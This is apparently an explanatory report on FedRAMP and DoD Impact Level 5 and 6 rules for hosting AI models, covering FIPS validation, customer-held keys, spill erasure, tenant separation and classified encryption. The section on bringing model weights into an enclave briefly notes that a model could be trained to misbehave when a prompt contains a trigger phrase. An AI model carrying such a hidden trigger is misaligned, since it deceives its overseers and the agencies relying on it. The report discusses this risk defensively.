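Until this autumn, a provider could rely on certificates under either FIPS 140-2 or its successor, FIPS 140-3. The government approved FIPS 140-3 in March 2019, and the CMVP began accepting modules for testing against it in September 2020. FIPS 140-3 takes its technical requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, but they differ little from those in FIPS 140-2. Most of the changes were to the procedures for testing and paperwork.

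On 21 September 2026, all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to the CMVP's historical list (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*). An agency may decide, after weighing the risk, to keep using a module with a historical certificate, unlike a revoked certificate, which vendors can no longer cite as proof of anything. NIST tells agencies that they should not include modules with historical certificates in new purchases, but its *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* supports buying and using them for existing systems.

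The difficulty was that many replacements were not ready. FedRAMP (2026) reported in July that the CMVP had 285 FIPS 140-3 modules in active review and that laboratories were testing another 234. It gave providers whose modules were about to lapse three options:

1. Move to a different module that already has a FIPS 140-3 certificate, using FedRAMP's process for significant changes.
2. Stay on the historical module until the new version gets its certificate, and track this as an open vulnerability.
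3. Move early to the new version while it is still in the queue, and track that as an open vulnerability.

FedRAMP told providers that it "cannot and will not help you make a decision here". It had given more guidance four years earlier, when a change in key-agreement rules moved many modules to the historical list at once. FedRAMP's *Status of Crypto Modules in Historical Status* (2022) gave providers instructions for each case. If the vendor had submitted a replacement for testing, the provider could record the problem as a vendor dependency. If the replacement was still in development, the provider had to check for known exploits of the old module. If there was no replacement, the provider had to plan a move to another module. FedRAMP limited those instructions to that transition, but it is still sensible to ask the same questions in that order.

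The queue for NIST review has since shortened. NIST's *Modules In Process List* had 181 modules on 30 November, more than a third fewer than FedRAMP's July figure for modules in review. The laboratories' list had barely changed, at 226. Several entries matter to anyone running AI in a government cloud: the hardware that holds keys for Amazon's Key Management Service, four versions of Google's BoringCrypto library, and, still in the laboratory, the module for Amazon's Nitro networking hardware. A company with a module on either list may already have an active certificate for an earlier version. Not every delay is NIST's fault, since dozens of the modules in review were waiting for a laboratory to answer the reviewers' comments.

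For High services, the second and third options probably have an end date. The 2026 rules require modules "with active validations" or update streams of them, and a historical certificate is not active. A new version still in the queue would not qualify as an update stream if its only underlying certificate is historical. Read literally, the rules require a High provider that relies on a historical certificate to have an active one by 1 June 2027 or change modules, even if it has recorded the issue as an open vulnerability.

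### Whether validation is worth the delay

The case against strict validation is strongest for patches. Attackers can exploit a flaw the day it is published, and a provider that waits for the patch to be validated leaves its customers relying on code that is certified but known to be faulty. FedRAMP also warns in its 2025 policy that pinning an operating system to a validated module often keeps other components on old versions with flaws of their own. If the rule is too burdensome, providers may leave data unencrypted, which FedRAMP says it wants to avoid encouraging.

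The delay is longer for new algorithms. OpenSSL 3.5 came out in April 2025 with ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two algorithms designed to withstand attack by quantum computers. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) reports that OpenSSL's module received its certificate in November 2026, about 19 months later. Suppliers must then build the certified version into their own products. If a supplier has compiled OpenSSL into its program, the customer cannot update OpenSSL separately and has to wait for a new release. Hurst found that by December, only 23 of 854 public validation records covered either algorithm. Under FedRAMP's October amendment, an update stream cannot shorten this wait.

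A FIPS certificate also does not guarantee that a module is secure. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026), a security blog post, lists several serious flaws in validated products, including a weakness in a YubiKey security key that the FIPS self-tests caused. The post still calls "no validation, no purchase" a sensible minimum for buyers, arguing that the programme drove a generation of worthless encryption products off the market.

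The better argument for keeping validation is that few agencies can inspect a cryptographic library. Without the certificate, they would again have to take the vendor's word or test each product themselves. Laboratory tests can also find mistakes that the vendor missed, and a patch written in a hurry may contain new ones. These benefits come mostly from testing a module before agencies start to depend on it and retesting it at intervals. They do not require delaying fixes between tests, and NIST and FedRAMP both now advise patching first.

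The weakness of patching first is that vendors have less reason to pay a laboratory for a retest once customers can use the new version. That is why the six-month deadline mattered, and its absence from the 2026 rules is a loss. FedRAMP's 2025 policy also recommended that vendors run NIST's automated algorithm tests on their modules, a cheaper check that they can repeat for every release once it is set up. These tests would catch a patch that broke AES, but not every kind of flaw. They would have missed Heartbleed, for example, because the mistake was in how OpenSSL handled one type of TLS message, not in its algorithms.

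## What does Impact Level 5 add?

FedRAMP High allows a provider to hold the keys to its customers' data, but at Impact Level 5 the Defense Department expects mission owners to control the keys to their stored data. The department also restricts who may share the provider's hardware, and sends most traffic through a checkpoint at the edge of its network. These rules protect stored prompts and answers better than they protect prompts in use, because a prompt must be decrypted for the model to process it.

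This section also uses the January 2025 guide (Version 1, Release 2), which DoD calls "constantly evolving". Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2026), a vendor's page from late August, lists Release 6 of December 2025 as current, although InfusionPoints had already described Release 7 by then. Bidders should check the newest text, especially on tenant separation, which DISA had marked as under review in January 2025.

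### How the baseline is built

A Level 5 assessment has up to three layers of controls:

1. The provider meets the FedRAMP High baseline.
2. It meets the department's additions, known as FedRAMP+. These include further controls from the NIST catalogue and different values for some controls that FedRAMP already requires. For example, the provider must lock an administrator's account after three failed logins.
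3. It applies CNSSI 1253, the instruction for national security systems. DISA uses that instruction's baseline for high confidentiality and integrity at Level 5 generally. If the data belongs to a national security system, the provider must also meet the controls that the instruction marks with a plus sign, which are the extra ones for such systems.

Some kinds of data, such as personal records, require additional sets of controls called overlays. Two services at Level 5 may therefore have passed different assessments. A mission owner with data from a national security system should check that the service's provisional authorization covers the extra controls.

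The third layer also affects how the blanks in the controls are filled. For national security systems, the department generally uses its own values, or CNSSI 1253's where it has none. For ordinary CUI, the guide's list of values has no entry for SC-8 or SC-28, the controls on data in transit and at rest. That mattered little while FedRAMP filled those blanks itself, but it now leaves them to providers.

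DISA has a separate rule for data in transit to software-as-a-service (SaaS) offerings. The provider must support encryption with validated modules for data travelling from the customer's terminal to the service's local network, and for copies sent to backup sites. SC-8 still covers traffic between servers inside that network.

Many of the requirements that Level 5 adds to FedRAMP High, including customer control of keys, already apply at Level 4. The table below lists the main differences between Levels 4 and 5 in the January 2025 guide. The tiers in the table are grades of federal background investigation. Release 7 has since changed the rules on staff.

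| | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP baseline | Moderate or High | High |
| Control of keys to stored data | Mission owner | Mission owner |
| Other customers on the same hardware | Allowed, with strong virtual separation | Federal government tenants only |
| Provider's administrators log in with | At least a one-time password as a second factor, or similar | A hardware token, in a login system dedicated to the government infrastructure |
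| Investigation of provider's staff | Tier 2 | Tier 2, or Tier 4 for staff with access to customer data |
| If the department cuts its network off from the internet | The service must keep working only if the contract requires it | The service must keep working for users on the department's network |

### Who holds the keys

In section 5.2.4 of the guide, DISA requires that mission systems at every Impact Level be able to encrypt stored data with the department in exclusive control of the keys. FedRAMP+ supports this rule with two controls that FedRAMP High does not require. SC-12(6), the enhancement mentioned earlier, covers physical control of keys, and SA-9(6) covers exclusive control of keys for material stored in or sent through an outside system.

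The mission owner must encrypt the virtual disks of its machines, its bulk file storage, and the records in any database that it does not solely control. It must use modules with a FIPS 140 validation at Level 1 or above, running in FIPS mode. It must also control each key from creation to destruction, which it can do in three ways:

- It can run its own key servers or hardware security modules inside the department's network. A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them internally, so that the keys need not leave it.
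- It can rent a dedicated hardware security module from the cloud provider and manage it alone.
- It can use the provider's key management service, if the National Security Agency (NSA) has evaluated and approved that service.

Only the first option clearly gives the department physical control, because the other two normally leave the keys on a device in the provider's building. DISA accepts all three, so "control" in practice means deciding who may use a key and when to destroy it. This is weaker than possession because it depends on the provider's software to enforce the mission owner's decisions.

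The third option is probably the most convenient, but it has the most conditions. Hardware security modules in the provider's key service need FIPS 140 Level 3 validation. The provider must keep its own staff away from customer keys and separate the processes that handle those keys from everything else. It must let customers import, export and permanently delete keys. When software has to use an unencrypted key, only the process that needs the key may have access to it, and the key may stay in memory no longer than necessary.

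An NSA evaluation takes at least three months. The agency studies the service's architecture, looks for weaknesses in its web interface, confirms its certificates and writes a risk recommendation. It prefers to test the platform directly but relies on the vendor's statements when it cannot. The guide is inconsistent about whether an evaluation is required. One passage recommends it, but the list of permitted options includes only NSA-approved services, so a cautious mission owner would treat it as required.

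Some cloud applications cannot work with customer-controlled keys. Before moving data into one, the mission owner must analyse the risk with the data owners. The analysis must consider that there may be no reliable way to clean up a data spill or ensure the data is gone when the contract ends. The mission owner's authorizing official must accept those risks.

This exception could matter for AI products because many are finished applications whose storage the customer cannot configure. DISA expects such services to encrypt stored data under keys that only the mission owner controls. Before granting a provisional authorization, it checks and records how far the product supports this, so a Level 5 authorization alone does not prove that a product offers customer-held keys. The mission owner has to read the assessment, then enable and manage the feature. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner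 SRG Overview* (2025) introduces the companion guide that covers the customer's side of this work.

### Erasing a spill by destroying its key

Customer-held keys also let the department destroy data that it cannot physically reach. A data spill occurs when someone puts classified information, or CUI, on a system not authorised to hold it. On an ordinary server, technicians would wipe or destroy the disks. In a cloud, many customers may share the disks, and the storage software copies and moves data so often that nobody may be able to tell which disks hold the spilled data.

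Cryptographic erasure avoids the problem by destroying the key and leaving the encrypted data where it is. Suppose a logistics office keeps 2,000 documents in a Level 5 service so that a language model can search them, and each document has its own key. An officer uploads a maintenance report that turns out to contain a Secret paragraph. The office could respond as follows:

1. It reports the spill through its normal channels and works out where the paragraph went. Besides the report itself, the text may be in the search index, in the log of a conversation where the model quoted it, and in backups.
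2. It deletes the keys to all of those copies. If the backup system encrypted its copy again under another key, the office must make sure that nobody can still recover the text through that route.
3. It confirms that the deletion is final. Some services keep deleted keys recoverable for a time in case of mistakes. The provider must state how long and must offer a way to make a deletion permanent.
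4. It deletes the encrypted files in the usual way, which frees the space for other data.
5. It removes any unencrypted copies, such as text in the memory of a running machine.

The other documents survive because they have different keys. If the office had encrypted the whole library under one key, erasing the paragraph would have meant losing all 2,000 documents or re-encrypting the others first. DISA therefore forbids using one key for all or large parts of a mission owner's data.

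In principle, the office can do all this without telling the provider about the spill, which matters because uncleared staff would learn from an alert where to find a classified document. In a hosted AI service, though, the fifth step may reveal the spill, because the provider runs the servers and the office may have to ask it to clear a cached conversation or restart a machine. For software services, DISA requires the provider to build in spill controls that the mission owner can operate, including encryption and deletion of single files or database records. DISA also requires a written plan for cleaning up spills, and a buyer of an AI service should check that the plan covers caches and search indexes.

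Deleting the key has no effect on a model's weights. If the office had already fine-tuned a model on the report (trained it further using the office's own documents), the model might still be able to reproduce the paragraph. The office would have to delete that version of the model as well.

If the spilled text was never encrypted in storage, the office has to use whatever deletion methods the service offers and judge how likely it is that someone could reconstruct the data. It may then decide it needs the provider's help.

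### What customer-held keys do for a language model

For software services, DISA's rule on customer-held keys covers stored data but excludes "customer data that requires real-time processing without retention", which the service has to read. The rule therefore doesn't apply to a prompt that the service answers and then discards, but it does apply to any copy the service saves.

In a common design, the service encrypts each saved conversation with a data key, and the customer's master key encrypts the data key. The master key stays inside a hardware security module. When the analyst from the earlier example reopens yesterday's conversation about the draft contract, the module decrypts the data key, and the service uses that key to decrypt the conversation and passes the text to the model. The provider's servers then have the whole conversation in plain text, even though the provider has never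 held the master key.

How much the keys help therefore depends on the threat:

| Threat | Do customer-held keys help? |
|---|---|
| A thief takes a disk from the data centre | Yes, though encryption under the provider's keys would help too |
| One of the provider's storage administrators opens the log store | Yes, if that administrator's account cannot use the key |
| An intruder takes over the server that runs the model | Not for prompts in memory, and not for any saved conversation the server is allowed to decrypt |
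| The provider keeps old backups after the contract ends | Yes, once the mission owner has destroyed the keys |
| The mission owner stops trusting the provider | It can cut off access to stored conversations, but cannot recall text that the provider has already decrypted |

The first benefit DISA lists for CUI is only that customer-held keys should limit access by insiders and hackers by making it take more work. For a hosted model, much of the work left for them is getting into a machine that is already decrypting the data.

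If a service saved nothing, the keys would have almost nothing to protect. It might still be safer, because an intruder could take only the prompts that passed through during the intrusion. But the department would lose the record of what its staff asked and what the model answered, which it might want for an investigation.

Confidential computing would narrow the gap, but the guide's rules on data protection, tenant separation and service architecture do not require it. A provider may offer it, and a mission owner may ask for it in the contract. If the customer holds the keys, the server's processor could produce a signed statement of which software it has loaded in its protected memory. The customer's key service would check the statement and release a data key only if the customer has approved that version of the software.

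The memory protection has to include the accelerators, where the model runs. If it covers only the main processor, the prompt becomes readable as soon as it moves to an accelerator. The approved software also still processes the text unencrypted, so a flaw in it could leak prompts, and a logging feature could save them. Even so, memory protection is the only measure discussed here that would keep a prompt from someone with administrative control of the server. The requirements omit it, which leaves a gap for AI services. The guide limits how long an unencrypted key may stay in memory but sets no similar limit for a prompt.

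For now, the department relies on controls over the people who could see the data. Anyone at the provider with access to systems holding Level 5 data must be a US citizen, national or "US person", a legal category that includes permanent residents. Under the January 2025 rules, an administrator with access to customer data needs a Tier 4 background investigation. If the provider grants access only for a particular task and only for as long as it takes, the supervising administrator needs Tier 4 and the subordinate needs Tier 2. These checks make a malicious insider less likely, but they don't stop an outsider who has taken over an administrator's account.

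### Who may share the hardware

The guide contradicts itself on how strictly a provider must separate Level 5 data from other customers' data. Its general passage on separation, which covers Levels 2, 4 and 5, allows logical separation, "and not necessarily physical separation", from other unclassified cloud infrastructure outside the department. Logical separation means that software keeps customers apart on shared machines. However, the specific rule for Level 5 requires physical separation from tenants outside the federal government, such as the public and state or local agencies.

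The specific rule should prevail because it is more detailed and matches the guide's glossary, which defines a federal community cloud as one with resources dedicated to federal use and physically separate from nonfederal customers. The passages are also compatible if the general one, at Level 5, refers to other federal agencies. Logical separation is enough between the department and those agencies, and between one mission and another.

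DISA said in a note to the Level 5 rule that it was reviewing the section with the NSA, in light of a policy on national security systems in the cloud. The section may therefore change, so a provider should not build a data centre that complies only under the more permissive reading.

Physical separation applies to servers, storage and the network that connects them, but not to the building, so a provider can put Level 5 machines in the same hall as commercial ones. The guide is less clear about management systems. It counts them as part of the infrastructure, but elsewhere it allows a provider to manage a government service from systems that also interact with its other services. It leaves officials to consider how separate management systems are from customer-facing ones when they accept the risk.

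Under this rule, a lab needs separate accelerators for a Level 5 model. It cannot answer military prompts on the machines that serve its public chatbot, even with a separate encryption key for each customer, and it cannot use idle Level 5 machines to serve commercial users. This probably makes the service more expensive and may delay new models that need a lot of hardware.

Federal customers can still share those accelerators with one another. To save time, inference servers often process prompts from several users in one batch, so an Army prompt and an Agriculture Department prompt could be in the same chip's memory at the same time. The guide requires logical separation between them but does not define what that means within a batch. An assessor would have to decide whether it is enough for the model server to track which data belongs to which prompt. A mission owner uncomfortable with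 this could ask for dedicated machines.

Level 5 data must also stay under US jurisdiction. A provider must keep it within the United States and its outlying areas unless it is on DoD premises or the responsible official authorises another location.

### The network access point

Most Defense Department users reach a Level 5 cloud through NIPRNet, the department's main unclassified network. Traffic between NIPRNet and an outside cloud at Level 4 or 5 must pass through a Boundary Cloud Access Point, a set of firewalls and monitoring devices between the two networks, unless the department's chief information officer grants a waiver. Parts of the department that do not use NIPRNet connect through their own approved boundaries.

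The access point protects the department's network from the cloud. It lets in replies to the department's own requests and blocks traffic that starts in the cloud unless someone has specifically authorised it. It does not protect the application in the cloud, so an intruder who reached an AI service from the internet would not pass through it.

To get a provisional authorization, a provider must offer a private connection that avoids the internet. This may be as simple as a fibre cable between two routers in a building where both networks have equipment. The provider must also show that nobody could use its cloud as a back door from the internet into NIPRNet, which matters because many Level 5 clouds are connected to the internet.

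Traffic that goes through the access point still needs encryption. The access point's basic detection of malicious traffic works on unencrypted data, so it does not inspect prompts sent over an encrypted connection.

Because a Level 5 service must keep working without the internet, the provider has to design it so that users on NIPRNet can do without internet connections. A model that runs entirely in the Level 5 cloud can continue to answer, but a web search feature would fail. So would a service that had to contact a licence server or a safety filter on the lab's public network before each answer.

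### What the provider may do with the data

Since the provider's servers must decrypt prompts, encryption cannot stop the provider from using them for other purposes. DISA restricts such use through ownership and contract rules that apply at every Impact Level. The department owns the data that its users put into a service or create there, unless the contract provides otherwise. The provider may use that data only as the contract specifies, including as needed to deliver the service. It may not "data mine" the department's email, files, databases or communications for any purpose outside the contract.

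A lab therefore may not train its next model on Level 5 prompts unless the contract allows it. The same limit applies to less obvious uses, such as having staff read conversations to improve a product or using prompts to test a new model. Prompts clearly count as the department's data because its users enter them. A model's answers probably do too, as data that users create in the service, but the guide leaves it to the contract to settle rights over some material that the service itself creates, so a mission owner would benefit from a contract that explicitly covers answers.

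Logs are harder to classify. By default, the provider owns the records it creates about the use and management of the service, including records for billing, capacity planning and detecting malicious activity. A count of the words each office sent to the model falls under this rule. Ownership is less clear when an abuse filter saves suspicious prompts, because the log may belong to the provider while the text inside it belongs to the department. The guide does not specify which rule applies, so the contract should state whether the provider may keep flagged prompts, for how long, who may read them, and whether the mission owner's keys encrypt them.

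## What changes at Impact Level 6?

Impact Level 6 is for information classified up to Secret. The provider must run the service on dedicated machines, on a closed network, in a building approved for classified work. If Secret data leaves that building on an ordinary network line, it needs NSA-approved encryption, and a FIPS 140 certificate alone is not enough. Inside the building, locked rooms and cleared staff provide much of the protection.

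### A closed cloud

Users reach a Level 6 service through private connections to SIPRNet, the department's network for Secret information. DISA also allows other circuits approved under CNSSP-11, a national policy on buying security products. An analyst therefore cannot open the service on the laptop they use for unclassified email.

The provider must dedicate the whole infrastructure to the service and keep it separate from its other clouds. Unlike at Level 5, the building needs approval for classified work, and the enclave may contain only the service's own processing, storage and management systems. Administrators must work from machines that belong to the enclave.

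As at Level 5, logical separation between federal customers is enough, and DISA's data protection and separation rules do not require encrypted memory.

DISA expects Impact Level 6 infrastructure to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial cloud. It does not consider this infrastructure commercially available, because only a company under contract to a federal department may offer it.

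At Level 6, the department also has a right to conduct penetration tests, in which it attacks the service to look for weaknesses. Schellman, a firm that assesses cloud providers, lists this right among the main additions DISA made when it rewrote its guide.

### The Classified Information Overlay

A Level 6 assessment starts from the requirements for a Level 5 service that holds a national security system's data: the FedRAMP High baseline, the FedRAMP+ additions and the controls for national security systems. It then adds the Classified Information Overlay, a set of extra controls and values for classified data. *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), the current text of Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) Instruction 1253, lists classified information among the situations the CNSS baselines do not address and refers readers to the overlay.

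The overlay takes precedence when its value for a control differs from the one in FedRAMP or in Appendix D of DISA's guide, which lists the department's own values. It can also change controls that the appendix does not mention. Appendix D already sets some different values for Secret accounts. For example, an administrator whose account uses a SIPRNet token is allowed five failed logins before a lockout instead of three, but a different number in the overlay would replace that limit.

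The provider is responsible for some of the overlay's controls, and the mission owner is responsible for the rest. Officials can adjust the resulting list to fit a system, but CNSS does not let them drop a control merely because the provider cannot meet it. They have to record the gap and its risks.

Appendix D has no entry for SC-13, just as it has none for SC-8 or SC-28, and the guide does not reprint the overlay. An older edition, DISA's *Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* (2016), did give values for these controls or their enhancements. DISA has since replaced that edition, but its values show how the department read the controls for Secret data:

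| Control | DISA's 2016 value for classified data |
|---|---|
| SC-8(1), encryption in transit | Prevent disclosure and detect changes, unless a hardened or alarmed distribution system protects the line |
| SC-12(2), symmetric keys | NSA-approved key management |
| SC-13, types of cryptography | NSA-approved cryptography to protect the information, and FIPS-validated cryptography for digital signatures and hashing |
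| SC-28, data at rest | Protect confidentiality and integrity |

For SC-8(1), the 2022 CNSS instruction lists the same two aims, preventing disclosure and detecting changes. FedRAMP's decision to let providers set their own parameters therefore matters less at Level 6, because CNSS has already set this one. CNSS also adds SC-8(2), which requires the provider to protect information while preparing it for transmission and while receiving it. This covers a prompt that a load balancer has decrypted and is about to pass on, though SC-8(2) does not specify encryption as the method.

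For SC-13, FedRAMP's older text allowed either FIPS-validated or NSA-approved cryptography, but DISA's 2016 value allowed only NSA-approved cryptography for protecting classified information. DISA's restriction very likely still applies, since CNSS Instruction 4031 also requires NSA-approved cryptography to protect national security systems and the information in them.

The requirement for stored data is less clear. DISA's rule on customer-held keys applies here too, but DISA's sentence on FIPS-validated modules refers only to CUI. Read with the 2016 values, this suggests that encryption protecting Secret files should have NSA approval. Not every disk in a guarded room may need it, because the room already keeps uncleared people away from the disk. The case for NSA-approved encryption is much stronger if a disk is going to leave the building. A mission owner should check the overlay's value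 for SC-28 and ask which module encrypts the disks.

### Two links, one inside the room and one outside

A Secret AI service might run a large model across two racks in an approved room and copy its conversation logs every night to a second approved site 40 miles away, over fibre leased from a telephone company. The link between the racks and the link between the sites both carry Secret information, but they need different protection.

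An older Defense Department control, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *ECCT 2*, requires classified data to be separately encrypted with NSA-approved cryptography when it crosses a network cleared only for a lower level. This applies to the nightly copy, because it travels over public fibre that is not cleared for any level, but not to traffic between the racks, because that network is cleared for Secret.

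Instruction 4031 could be read as requiring NSA-approved cryptography on every wire, but it probably does not, because the government has protected distribution systems, the guarded lines described earlier, for carrying classified information unencrypted.

The link between the racks may still need ordinary encryption. The current CNSS value for SC-8(1) has no exception for physical protection. The exception in DISA's 2016 guide was for a hardened or alarmed line, and a plain cable in a locked room may not qualify. A provider that leaves the link unencrypted would have to persuade the authorizing official that the room offers equivalent protection.

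Encrypting traffic between the racks also makes practical sense, because a locked door does not stop a cleared technician or an intruder who has taken over a server. CNSS wrote its baselines on the assumption that insider threats exist and that skilled, persistent attackers may already be inside national security systems. Encryption would at least prevent someone who copied the traffic from reading it without the keys.

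For the public fibre, the operator has two realistic choices:

- It can put an NSA-certified encryptor, often called a Type 1 device, at each end of the line.
- It can encrypt the data twice with approved commercial products, under an NSA programme called Commercial Solutions for Classified, so that the second layer still protects the data if the first one fails.

In theory, the operator could instead use a hardened or alarmed line for the whole 40 miles, but building one would rarely make sense.

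The NSA presents the commercial programme as a secure alternative to products built for the government and as a response to customers who want current technology quickly. Dunker and Green, in *CSfC Overview*, quote a policy that makes a commercial solution the first option to consider. According to Curtiss-Wright's *Leveraging Secure Commercial Routing Technology to Protect Data-in-motion*, a vendor's paper, the two layers can be both hardware, both software, or one of each.

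In this example, one device at the first site would encrypt the logs, and a second device would encrypt the result before it entered the public fibre. The second site would remove the layers in reverse order. Someone tapping the fibre would have to break both layers. The benefit depends on the layers not sharing a flaw, so two copies of a product with the same bug would be a poor choice.

The NSA publishes specifications, called capability packages, and expects customers to register each solution, so buying two products is not enough for approval. In *Commercial Solutions for Classified Program (CSfC)*, the NSA asks customers to contact it when they decide to build a solution, because departures from the specification found at the end can waste a lot of everyone's time.

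The NSA also specifies the algorithms, in its Commercial National Security Algorithm (CNSA) Suite, which replaced Suite B. ATO Pathways' *The application must implement NSA-approved cryptography to protect classified information*, a copy of a federal security rule, lists AES with 256-bit keys for encryption and elliptic-curve Diffie-Hellman (ECDH) for agreeing on keys. ECDH would not withstand a large quantum computer. This is a particular risk for the fibre, because someone could record the encrypted logs today and decrypt them years later. The NSA is moving users to algorithms that should withstand such a computer, so anyone buying encryptors now should check the current suite.

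### Clearing the building and the staff

A company cannot get a Level 6 authorization for its own data centre without first having classified work to do there. The building needs a facility clearance, which is the government's decision that a company may handle classified information at a site. Clearances for companies and their staff come under the National Industrial Security Program, which the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) administers for the department. For a service in the provider's own building, DISA describes a process that runs roughly as follows:

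1. A federal department awards a contract that involves classified information. With it comes a DD-254, the form that sets out the contract's security requirements.
2. DCSA uses that contract as the basis for clearing the facility.
3. An accredited outside assessor tests the service against the Level 6 controls.
4. DISA and DCSA jointly validate the assessor's report, and DISA decides whether to grant a provisional authorization.
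5. The mission owner's authorizing official decides whether to sign an ATO, as at the other levels.

This conflicts with the department's purchasing rules, which generally require a provisional authorization before the contract. DISA acknowledges that a newcomer cannot meet this requirement. The department's chief information officer can waive the requirement. A private service run from government premises can win a contract first and get its authorization before anyone uses it. A company may also already have a building cleared for another contract.

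This favours companies that already run Secret clouds. An AI lab could run its model in one of those clouds instead of building a data centre and getting it cleared, though its software would still need an assessment.

If the service runs in a military data centre, DoD's own assessors check it. A company managing the service there must still maintain the appropriate facility and personnel clearances.

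The rules for staff are also stricter than at Level 5. Appendix D applies three maintenance controls only at Level 6. In NIST's catalogue, MA-5(2) requires people who maintain classified systems to hold clearances for the information on them, MA-5(3) requires them to be US citizens, and MA-5(4) restricts the use of foreign nationals. A permanent resident who could replace a failed accelerator in a Level 5 cloud could not normally do so at Level 6. Providers should check this against the June 2026 release of the guide.

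A person with a clearance can still steal data, so DCSA (2020) includes minimum measures against insider threats in its manual for assessing contractors' classified systems. The manual draws on the same NIST catalogue and CNSS instruction as the cloud rules, so a provider should recognise many of the controls.

### What is not public

The NSA publishes the capability packages, which explain how to build the two layers of encryption, but classifies its assessments of the risks that remain with each one. NSA's *Capability Packages* directs customers to copies of the risk assessments on SIPRNet and on JWICS, a network for Top Secret information, or to an NSA office that can supply them.

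Information about particular services is also restricted. AWS tells customers to ask their account executive for the list of services in its Secret Region. If a cloud serves only the Defense Department, its assessment package appears in the department's own catalogue, because FedRAMP's excludes private clouds.

A bidder should get the current CNSS overlay before designing its encryption. CNSS issues overlays as separate attachments to Instruction 1253, so the instruction and DISA's guide do not together contain all the Level 6 requirements.

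### Bringing a model's weights into the enclave

A lab that trains its model on unclassified systems has to move the weights into a network that those systems cannot connect to directly. The public rules allow for moving them on removable media, such as an encrypted drive that a cleared person carries into the building, or through a cross-domain solution, a device that passes approved data between networks of different classifications and blocks the rest. CNSS refers to a national policy on the risks of removable media and to a separate overlay for cross-domain solutions. DISA's Appendix D includes a related control, SC-46, for services that use a cross-domain solution.

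These are general rules for data of any kind. Applied to a model, they suggest a sequence like this:

1. The lab packages the weights with the software that runs them, and computes a hash of each file, a short value that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. Staff scan the package for malicious code and move it across by one of the two routes.
3. Inside the enclave, staff compute the hashes again and compare them with the lab's values, which they have received separately.
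4. They store the weights, load them onto the accelerators and test the model before users get access.

The controls offer some support for the third step. CNSS includes SA-10(1), which requires developers to provide a way to check that nobody has altered their software or firmware. A literal reader might exclude weights because they are arguably data, but changing them can change how the model behaves, just as changing its code can.

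A matching hash proves only that the enclave received the file the lab sent, not that the model is safe to use. A scanner can look for known malicious code in the software, but nobody can inspect a model's billions of weights and rule out that someone trained it to misbehave when a prompt contains a certain phrase. The mission owner has to rely on testing and on the lab's security during training.

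Updates follow the same route. DISA requires 30 days' notice of a significant change, which it defines as one likely to affect the system's security, and an outside assessor must examine the service after the change. A provider that makes a change affecting the system's risk without approval can lose its provisional authorization.

The guide does not specify whether a new version of a model counts as a significant change. Replacing the weights on the same servers might not count. A version that can also run code or search the office's files probably would, because it gives an attacker new ways to reach data. Labs now release models every few months, so a month's notice followed by an assessment could leave Secret users a version or more behind.

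Moving information out of the enclave is harder than moving it in. On its public service, a lab can study error reports and flagged conversations soon after something goes wrong. At Level 6, those records may contain Secret information, so someone has to review them before they go to an unclassified network. The lab may need cleared engineers who can investigate problems inside the enclave.

The same applies to weights that change inside the enclave. If a mission owner fine-tunes a model on Secret documents, it makes sense to treat the new weights as Secret too. The lab could not then take them back to its ordinary systems to improve them. When the lab releases a better base model, the mission owner would have to bring it into the enclave and repeat the fine-tuning there.

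## Which frontier models are offered at each level, and who runs the cloud?

Services approved for Impact Level 5 now offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Nvidia, but the labs run few of those services themselves. OpenAI has its own FedRAMP certification, but only at Moderate, and most customers who need its models at High or Level 5 get them through Amazon. The best-documented offering for Secret data is Anthropic's Claude, also on Amazon's cloud. But the Defense Department is removing Claude from its own systems and has barred contractors from using it in work for the department.

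### Products, clouds and levels

Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI let a customer use models from several developers through one cloud account. Prompts go to machines run by Amazon or Google, not by the lab that made the model. The table draws mainly on OpenAI's list of its government products and on Anthropic's *Claude for government*, with dates from the announcements discussed below.

| Product | Who runs the assessed cloud | Level | Date |
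|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise and OpenAI's API, FedRAMP versions | OpenAI | FedRAMP Moderate (20x) | April 2026 |
| OpenAI's GPT and GPT OSS models in Bedrock | AWS, in GovCloud | FedRAMP High, IL4, IL5 | June 2026 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | AWS, in GovCloud | FedRAMP High, IL5 | Listed in 2026 |
| ChatGPT Gov | Microsoft, with the agency hosting the application | OpenAI lists none | Not listed |
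| Claude for Government | Palantir | FedRAMP High | Plan announced April 2025 |
| Claude in Bedrock | AWS, in GovCloud | FedRAMP High, IL4, IL5 | June 2025 |
| Claude Gov models in Bedrock | AWS, in its Secret and Top Secret regions | IL6 and Top Secret | Listed in 2026 |
| Claude on Vertex AI | Google | FedRAMP High, IL2 | April 2025 |
| Gemini on Vertex AI, and Gemini Enterprise | Google | IL5 | Google's cloud authorised in 2022 |
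| Gemini for Government, ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government on GenAI.mil | The Defense Department runs the portal | IL5 | December 2025 (Gemini), August 2026 (the others) |
| Meta's Llama in Bedrock | AWS, in GovCloud | FedRAMP High, IL4, IL5 | June 2025 |
| Nvidia's Nemotron in Bedrock | AWS, in GovCloud | FedRAMP High, IL4, IL5 | June 2026 |

A cloud's authorization does not cover every model it hosts. Google's cloud has a Level 5 authorization, but Anthropic lists Claude on Vertex AI at FedRAMP High, not Level 5. Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* lists generative AI on Vertex AI as a Level 5 service, with only "Gemini" in brackets after it. A buyer has to check the authorization for the specific model in the region where it will be used.

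### OpenAI's own service

On 27 April 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached FedRAMP Moderate through the 20x route for ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations, and for its API, which other software uses to send requests to its models. The models then available to agencies included GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI (2026). Because 20x has so far covered only services hosted on clouds with a Rev5 certification, OpenAI presumably runs these services on another company's infrastructure. An agency that wants to trace the encryption down to that infrastructure may need the other company's FedRAMP package as well.

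The government version has fewer features than the commercial one. As described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, it has these limits:

- In a web browser, users get only the ordinary chat mode. The desktop application adds Codex, automations and a mode for longer tasks.
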